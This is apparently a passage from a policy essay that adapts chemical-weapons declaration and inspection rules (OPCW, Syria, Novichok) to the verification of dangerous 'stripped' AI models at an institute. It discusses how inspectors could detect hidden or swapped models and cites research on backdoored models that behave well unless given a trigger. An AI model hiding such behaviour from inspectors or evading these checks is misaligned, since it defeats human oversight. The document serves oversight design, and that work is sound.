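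The regulator can check the entries against other documents. The site rules require a review between runs, so the 125 runs should have produced 125 reviews, as well as test results. If the hours doubled the following year but the institute published and reported nothing new, the regulator would have good reason to ask what the model was doing.

The plan for the coming year can be shorter. The institute might say it expects to train up to six more variants of the same small model for auditors and strip up to two new large models for cyber testing. It should describe the kind of work rather than each model, because it can't know in October what developers will release the following summer.

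### What needs advance notice

Advance notice is useful only if somebody can use the waiting time to object or prepare. It makes no sense for an ordinary misaligned variant, because researchers can train one in about an hour and the regulator could do little with 30 days' notice except delay the work. But a state that sends a stripped model abroad can't effectively get it back, so the regulator needs to know before the transfer.

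| Event | When the regulator must know |
|---|---|
| New site or outside connection | 180 days before |
| Transfer of a stripped model to another state | 30 days before, from both states |
| First stripped version of a new base model | 3 working days before, or at the time if the test is urgent |
| Variant of a kind not in the yearly plan | Before training, by amending the plan |
| Variant of a kind in the plan | The same day, through the log |
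| Copying, loading or deleting | The same day, through the log |
| Suspected theft, or a model acting on outside systems | Within 24 hours |

The urgent case in the third row corresponds to the saxitoxin exception. If a developer gives the institute two weeks to test a model before release, a wait of even a few days uses up much of the testing time. The institute could start immediately as long as it gave notice when it started and stayed within its existing permit. It would have to explain the urgency afterwards, so that staff didn't treat every test as an emergency.

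States also need to agree on what a transfer is. In 2008 the OPCW's members defined imports and exports of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals as physical movement between states, excluding goods in transit. That definition doesn't suit AI models, because an encrypted file is useless without its key, and a researcher abroad can use a model that never leaves the sealed room. A transfer should count as occurring when the sender prepares a key for the recipient's accelerators, and nobody should send the weights unencrypted. The declaration should list remote use from another state as foreign access.

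Controlling the keys also helps enforce the ban on onward transfer. If the sender prepares keys only for named accelerators and the recipient can't extract the model key, the recipient can send a third state the encrypted file but not a working model. The sender keeps its own copy, so both states must list the model in their next declarations.

### Keeping the declaration from helping a thief

A thief who obtained a full declaration would learn which site has the most useful model, what the model can do and who can release its keys. The equipment inventory and diagrams that Part VI requires could also help the thief plan a break-in at an AI site.

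The OPCW lets states choose a confidentiality grade for each field. If a state leaves the grade blank, the OPCW normally treats the field as unclassified. An AI agreement should instead treat an ungraded field as highly protected, since a forgotten grade could otherwise expose a weak point. A state can even insist that its name be withheld. The OPCW's public reports still refer to one of the eight states that declared chemical weapons only as "a State Party."

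Keeping every country's declarations of stripped models in one place creates another risk, because they would attract the best-equipped spies. In April 2018, Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers who they said had tried to break into the OPCW's network from a car parked next to its headquarters. The OPCW has a secure system for sending classified documents, but at the end of 2024 only 66 of its 193 States Parties had registered users.

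The safest approach is to keep the most sensitive details at the site. The institute could write down its floor plan, the serial numbers of its accelerators and the names of the people who can release keys, then send the international body only a hash of the document. Inspectors could read the original when they visit and check that it produces the same hash. This would keep the institute from swapping the document before the visit, and someone who stole the declaration would get only the hash.

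A short document is easy to guess from its hash. If the institute has 60 staff and four of them can release keys, there are only 487,635 possible groups of four. A thief who knew the staff list and the document's format could hash every possibility in about a second and see which one matched. The institute should add a long random number to each document before hashing it, and keep that number at the site as well.

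## Inspecting declared sites and finding undeclared ones

A declaration is of little use unless inspectors check it on site. The OPCW inspects the Schedule 1 facilities that states declare and rarely finds serious problems there. It has had much more trouble finding sites that states have hidden, and an AI model is far easier to hide than a chemical weapons programme.

### What Schedule 1 inspectors have to establish

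Inspectors check different things at each kind of site, according to Part VI on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. At the single small-scale facility, they check that the state has declared its production correctly and has stayed within one tonne. At the smaller approved facilities, they check that the site makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, that the declared quantities are correct and fit the needs of the stated purpose, and that nobody diverts the chemicals to another use.

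Oddly, Part VI includes need in the inspection aims only for the smaller sites. A state must justify its quantities everywhere, but inspectors at the main facility have no express instruction to ask whether 300 kilograms of mustard gas is more than a programme of glove tests requires. An AI agreement should have inspectors ask about need at every site, because they can't check a model against a quantity limit as they can a chemical.

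Before a new facility starts work, the state and the OPCW must conclude a facility agreement setting out detailed inspection procedures for that site. States whose facilities already existed when they joined the Convention had 180 days to do so. An initial inspection checks the facility against its technical description. Part VI sets no fixed interval for later inspections. Their number, length and intensity depend on the risk posed by the chemicals, the facility and the work done there.

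The UK government's guide *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains what an inspection involves. The OPCW gives at least 24 hours' notice before its inspectors enter the country, and the host must then get them to the site within 12 hours. A team usually has two to four members. Inspections of Schedule 1 sites have no time limit, while those of Schedule 3 sites normally last up to 24 hours. After a briefing and perhaps a tour, the inspectors examine the buildings, then compare up to three years of declarations with the original records. They also calculate a mass balance to check the site's stock, a method that doesn't work for files.

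Hosts can protect unrelated secrets through what the guide calls managed access. Staff may cover equipment, remove papers or log off computers. They may also let the inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet at random instead of opening them all. The guide advises companies to use these measures sparingly, since a site that routinely hides things will look suspicious.

### What the inspections find

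The OPCW carried out 200 inspections of laboratories and chemical plants in 2024. The Schedule 1 inspections took 229 inspector-days, or about 21 each.

| Type of site | Inspections in 2024 | Share of inspectable sites | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 39% | 20.8 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 18% | 18.0 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 3% | 9.8 |
| Other chemical production | 137 | 3% | 8.3 |

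The OPCW again carried out 200 inspections in 2025, including 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). At that rate, it would take about two and a half years to visit all 28 Schedule 1 facilities, which matches the UK's experience of a visit every two to three years. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its Director-General warned that rising travel costs and poor security might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

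Inspectors grade the problems they find. For a minor error, they ask the site for further information. They record an "issue requiring further attention" if, for example, a plant has left out an activity or badly misstated its production. The most serious grade is an "uncertainty", which they can assign if the records are too poor for a mass balance or if the host refuses them the access they need. In the UK, a company responsible for either failure can face prosecution.

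In 2024, inspectors recorded no uncertainties in any of the 200 inspections. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the site add information to its declaration. The absence of uncertainties is a good result, but it shows only that the sites had adequate records and gave enough access. Inspectors took and analysed samples in only six inspections, so they relied mostly on what they could see, read and count. A site with carefully falsified records might also have passed.

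### Preparing to inspect the institute

An AI inspectorate couldn't wait two and a half years between visits. At Anthropic's recent pace of one release every 84 days, almost eleven generations of models would appear in that time. The fictional institute should have one full inspection a year and occasional short visits with little notice. Four inspectors working for five days would take 20 inspector-days, close to the Schedule 1 average.

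The facility agreement would have to settle what equipment the inspectors use. OPCW teams bring their own in sealed bags, and British officials check it against an approved list and make sure the hard drives are blank before the team leaves. Letting inspectors bring their own computers would be too risky for AI, because any computer that can read a model's weights to check them may also be able to copy them. But the inspectors have no reason to trust a computer that the institute has prepared.

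Nuclear engineers have developed devices that check a warhead without revealing its design, by taking secret measurements and showing only a green or red light. An AI inspection machine could work the same way, reporting only "match" or "no match" and never leaving the sealed room. The institute could buy ten identical machines, and the inspectors would choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. They would have a good chance of finding out if the institute had rigged all ten, and only a one-in-ten chance of using the rigged machine if it had rigged just one.

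The OPCW has checked chemical stocks for almost thirty years. Researchers have tried most of the equivalent steps for AI only in laboratories, if at all. A method that works with a cooperative developer may also fail against a state that wants to cheat.

### Accelerators, cables and power

The inspectors would start with the 28 accelerators in the sealed room, because counting them is the easiest step. Anyone can move a serial-number label from one chip to another, so the inspectors should also check each chip electronically. Many modern data-centre accelerators contain a private key that software can't read. The inspection machine sends a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the machine checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The number is new each time, so a recorded answer from an earlier visit would fail. This identifies a genuine chip without revealing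 what it has been computing, but only if the manufacturer is honest and keeps its own keys safe.

Next, the inspectors would compare each cable with the network diagram and try to reach outside addresses from inside the room. They can also test the cap on outgoing data. If the cap is 1 Mbit/s, a 10-megabyte test file should take 80 seconds to send, so a file that arrives in five seconds means the cap isn't working. They would also search for wireless devices, but they can't tell from a short visit whether someone connected one last month or will connect one next week.

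Instruments left on site can monitor it between visits, as they do at chemical facilities. The most useful one for AI would be a sealed electricity meter on the accelerators' power supply. If each of the 16 accelerators for the stripped model draws about one kilowatt when busy, a 24-hour run on all of them uses 384 kilowatt-hours, so an unlogged run of that length would be obvious. Detailed power readings can reveal something about what a chip is computing, so the meter should report only hourly totals.

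The meter would not reveal theft, because copying the full stripped model to a drive uses less electricity than charging a phone. Seals on the storage cabinets and a camera on the door would be more useful.

### The weights and the model that actually ran

The inspection machine checks the stored model by calculating a hash of the model's weights and comparing it with the hash in the declaration. At two gigabytes a second, this takes about 18 minutes for the 2,100-gigabyte model. The machine reads the file in small blocks and needs to keep only the running result, so it never has to store a complete copy. The cryptography behind this check is well understood. The main risk is that the institute shows inspectors the declared file but normally uses another.

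A partial answer is to replay logged runs. The inspectors pick runs at random, give the declared model some of the same inputs with the same settings, and check whether it produces the same outputs. Suppose staff secretly used a different model in five of the year's 125 runs. If the inspectors replay part of 20 runs, they have a 59% chance of including at least one of the five, and with 50 runs the chance rises to 93%. The inspection machine can compare the outputs, so that the inspectors never see the institute's questions or the model's answers.

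Accelerators don't always round numbers the same way, and a tiny difference can lead a model to choose another word and continue differently from there. Inspectors would have to accept some mismatches, which might let a cheat hide a closely related model. *CertClaim* tackles a similar problem for coding services, but a state inspector's problem is harder because the opponent controls the building.

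If the hash doesn't match because staff have altered the model, fingerprinting can suggest whether the two versions are related, and the inspectors can then ask for the training records.

### Test prompts, logs and staff

Test prompts can show whether safeguards work as declared. The institute declared that it kept a biology filter on while it tested the stripped model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Staff could enter biology questions chosen by the inspectors, just as chemical plant staff take samples while inspectors watch. If the filter lets through 1% of such questions, asking 300 would reveal at least one failure about 95% of the time. The questions and any answers might help someone make a weapon, so neither should leave the room.

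Prompts are much less useful for finding something the institute has hidden. Hubinger and colleagues trained models that misbehave only in response to a trigger. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger could ask such a model thousands of questions and see nothing wrong, so a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no undeclared ability or tendency.

The inspectors would then read the event log and recalculate its hashes. Missing entries would interest them more than a broken hash. If the door record shows that someone spent an hour in the room at three in the morning, but the log has no entry for that hour, that person should explain why they were there. The inspectors can also ask to see the reviews and test results for a sample of runs. Staff may black out details of weaknesses they found in other people's software, as long as the documents still show that somebody did the work.

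Interviews come last because the inspectors will by then have specific questions. Article IX of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would have international officials interview people who work or have worked on restricted topics or in neighbouring fields, and would place permanent auditors in some high-risk organisations. The institute's staff know national secrets, so the government will want an official present. But an employee who has seen an illegal copy won't mention it in front of that official. The agreement should give staff a private way to contact the inspectorate and protect them from dismissal if they use it.

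At the end of the visit, the inspectors need a standard other than a mass balance for recording an uncertainty. They could record one if a log entry doesn't match the hash that the institute sent the regulator at the time, if accelerator hours remain unexplained, or if the institute refuses access that the facility agreement guarantees. A failed replay should probably lead to further questions instead, at least until researchers know how often replays fail at honest sites.

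### Challenge inspections

All of this takes place at a declared site. The Convention also provides for challenge inspections, which let a state that suspects another of cheating request an inspection of any place in that state, declared or not. According to the UK government's guide, the host gets only 12 hours' notice and the inspection may last up to 84 hours. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority, within 12 hours of receiving the request.

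According to the guide, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although several have held practice ones. The OPCW's annual report recorded no request in 2024 either. A government may hesitate because a search that finds nothing would embarrass it, and because a request might expose its spies or provoke a request in return.

States have preferred milder methods. In June 2025, Benin, Chad and Mauritania used another part of the Convention to ask Sudan to respond to allegations that chemical weapons had been used in its civil war, and Sudan answered in writing. Ukraine has invited OPCW experts three times to examine evidence from its war with Russia, and the experts confirmed the presence of a tear gas that armies may not use in war. Neither procedure lets inspectors search a site against the host's wishes.

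The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) says that the organisation's staff cannot start an investigation themselves. In June 2025, attacks hit a site in Karaj, Iran, close to a declared facility. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025) explains that the site was undeclared, so the OPCW had no mandate to inspect it or monitor its data. The case shows how completely the OPCW's routine powers depend on declarations, though it doesn't mean that Iran should have declared the site.

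A challenge inspection would also be too slow for software. The host may take up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it inside the disputed site. In the meantime, inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles. That makes sense for drums of chemicals, but in that time someone could send more than 460 copies of the institute's compressed model over a 10 Gbit/s line, and they could destroy the encryption key in a moment.

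An AI version should therefore start with an order to preserve evidence. Once notified, the suspected holder would have to keep its disks, logs and keys unchanged, and wiping any of them would itself be a violation. The same order should go to companies that rent accelerators or storage to the holder, because the holder doesn't control their records. The international body should also be able to ask for records without waiting for one government to accuse another. Governments would accept that more easily than a right to enter any building unannounced.

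### What the OPCW missed in Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared 26 chemical weapons sites. The OPCW's staff spent the next decade questioning gaps in that declaration, but most of the answers became available only after President Assad fled in December 2024. In March 2026, the OPCW said that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had visited 20 locations since March 2025. A sample from one undeclared site had tested positive for a chemical warfare agent, and samples from another contained signs of nerve agents.

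Dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets were found in Syria in May 2026 (AP, 2026). In August, OPCW teams confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. This was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons there since 2014 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد*, 2026). In November, another team found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

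Evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates, as a smaller case shows. In August 2025, experts from the old weapons programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors asked the new authorities to leave the cylinders in place, but security problems delayed the visit until 27 January 2026. By then the cylinders were gone, and officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The team found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, and took eight samples from empty storage containers at the base.

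Syria offers some support to both sides of the argument about inspections. The old government failed to convince the OPCW that its declaration was complete. Inspectors had good reasons for doubt, including a chemical they detected at a research centre in 2018, which Syria had still not explained six years later. But they found the bombs only after a change of government, with the help of former officials willing to talk and tens of thousands of pages of documents.

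An undeclared model would probably leave inspectors less evidence than the cylinders did. In the cylinder case, inspectors arrived 34 days late and still had scrap metal to examine. If the institute's stripped model had been on a drive at that base, and someone had copied it elsewhere and wiped the drive, inspectors might have found nothing. Former staff would probably be the best source of evidence, as they were for the cylinders.

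### Novichok and the small hidden stock

In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, attackers used Novichok in Salisbury. The UK held Russia responsible, which Russia denied. In June 2018, two people in nearby Amesbury fell ill after handling a discarded perfume bottle containing the same type of agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. In 2020, a Novichok-type agent poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who recovered.

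Navalny died in prison in February 2024. Two years later, the governments of France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK said that samples from his body showed he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog. Epibatidine is not on any of the Convention's schedules, though the OPCW's head says that it is more toxic than VX and that laboratories have been able to make it since the 1990s.

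In these cases, investigators found the poison only after someone had used it. The amounts were tiny, and routine inspections aren't designed to find a few grams in an undeclared laboratory. A stored copy of a hazardous model is also easy to hide, like that perfume bottle and unlike a Syrian bomb depot.

The absence of a Schedule 1 plan is not by itself evidence that a state is hiding a facility. According to the OPCW, Russia is not among the 24 states that filed plans for 2026, but neither are Germany and Italy. A state that makes no Schedule 1 chemicals, or makes them only in exempt laboratories, has no plan to file. A state may also use small imported amounts without having a declarable facility, and Russia and Germany both reported transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2024. An AI inspectorate should likewise not assume that a country with no designated facility is hiding one, because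 the country may be using a partner's facility or doing only exempt research.

### What hidden work leaves behind

The chance of discovering undeclared work depends largely on the equipment and people it needs. The figures for people below are rough guesses.

| Hidden activity | What it leaves or uses | People who know |
|---|---|---|
| Making tonnes of nerve agent | Residues, precursor orders, special equipment, waste | Hundreds |
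| Making a few grams | Residues in one laboratory | A few |
| Training a large new model | Tens of thousands of accelerators, very high power use | Hundreds |
| Running the stripped model | 8 to 16 accelerators, or a cloud bill | A few |
| Making a small misaligned variant | One accelerator for about an hour | One |
| Storing either model | A drive | One |

Large AI projects are the easiest to find. A site with 50,000 accelerators, each using 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, draws 70 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of American homes. Other governments can see the buildings and power lines from satellites, and chip makers know where they shipped the hardware. But running the stripped model on 16 accelerators takes about as much power as two home chargers for electric cars, which satellites can't distinguish from ordinary office use.

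Undeclared projects can also be discovered when someone involved reports them. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. Over five years, the chance that somebody reports a project with 100 people is more than 99%. With three people, it is 14%. The real rates may be far lower where speaking out is dangerous, but a small project will still be much less likely to be reported than a large one.

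Even if another state obtained a hidden model, it might struggle to prove the model's origin. When Ukraine handed over a grenade shell and soil samples from an incident in September 2024, OPCW experts checked how Ukraine had handled them and examined the time and location data in the accompanying digital files. Two laboratories then analysed the samples separately. A model file has no physical traces to analyse, and a copy taken from a government server is identical to one downloaded from a criminal forum, so the state would also need server records or a witness.

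Some of these hidden activities, such as work on an unregistered misaligned variant of a weak model, would put few people at risk. The inspectorate should spend its limited time on stripped models above the capability threshold and on the organisations able to make them.

### Whether inspections only watch the honest

A sceptic could argue that inspectors would spend 20 days a year at an institute with nothing to hide while the dangerous copy of the model sat on a drive somewhere else. Only the compliant institute would pay for seals, meters and staff time. Syria kept chemical weapons hidden for more than a decade despite repeated inspections, so, on this view, a government could surely hide a file.

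The usual reply is that a duty to declare makes undeclared possession a violation, whatever the holder intended. An employee who sees an unregistered stripped model also has something definite to report, instead of a vague suspicion about the company's motives. A cloud provider can require a permit number before it rents out accelerators for such a model, just as a chemical supplier can ask for a licence. These are real advantages, but they all depend on somebody coming across the model, so the rule changes very little if a careful holder keeps one copy and tells nobody.

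Inspections of honest sites are also more valuable than the sceptic allows, because much of the danger in a rivalry comes from what each government imagines the other is doing in its official laboratories. After the Salisbury attack, Russian officials suggested that the poison might have come from Porton Down. The UK could point to years of OPCW inspections there, although these offered only partial reassurance because no schedule yet covered Novichoks. Without similar inspections for AI, a government that hears of a rival's stripped model may assume the worst and build a larger one.

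Declared sites will also hold many of the best stripped models, since testing them properly takes accelerators and skilled staff. A visit that finds a broken seal or a fast outside connection may prevent a theft that would create an undeclared copy. That alone would probably justify the institute's 20 inspector-days.

The sceptic is still right about copies that have already escaped, because no inspection method described here would reliably find one. Even if every declared site passes inspection, a government that joins an AI agreement should keep repairing weaknesses in its networks and watching for attacks, on the assumption that someone it can't inspect also has a stripped model.
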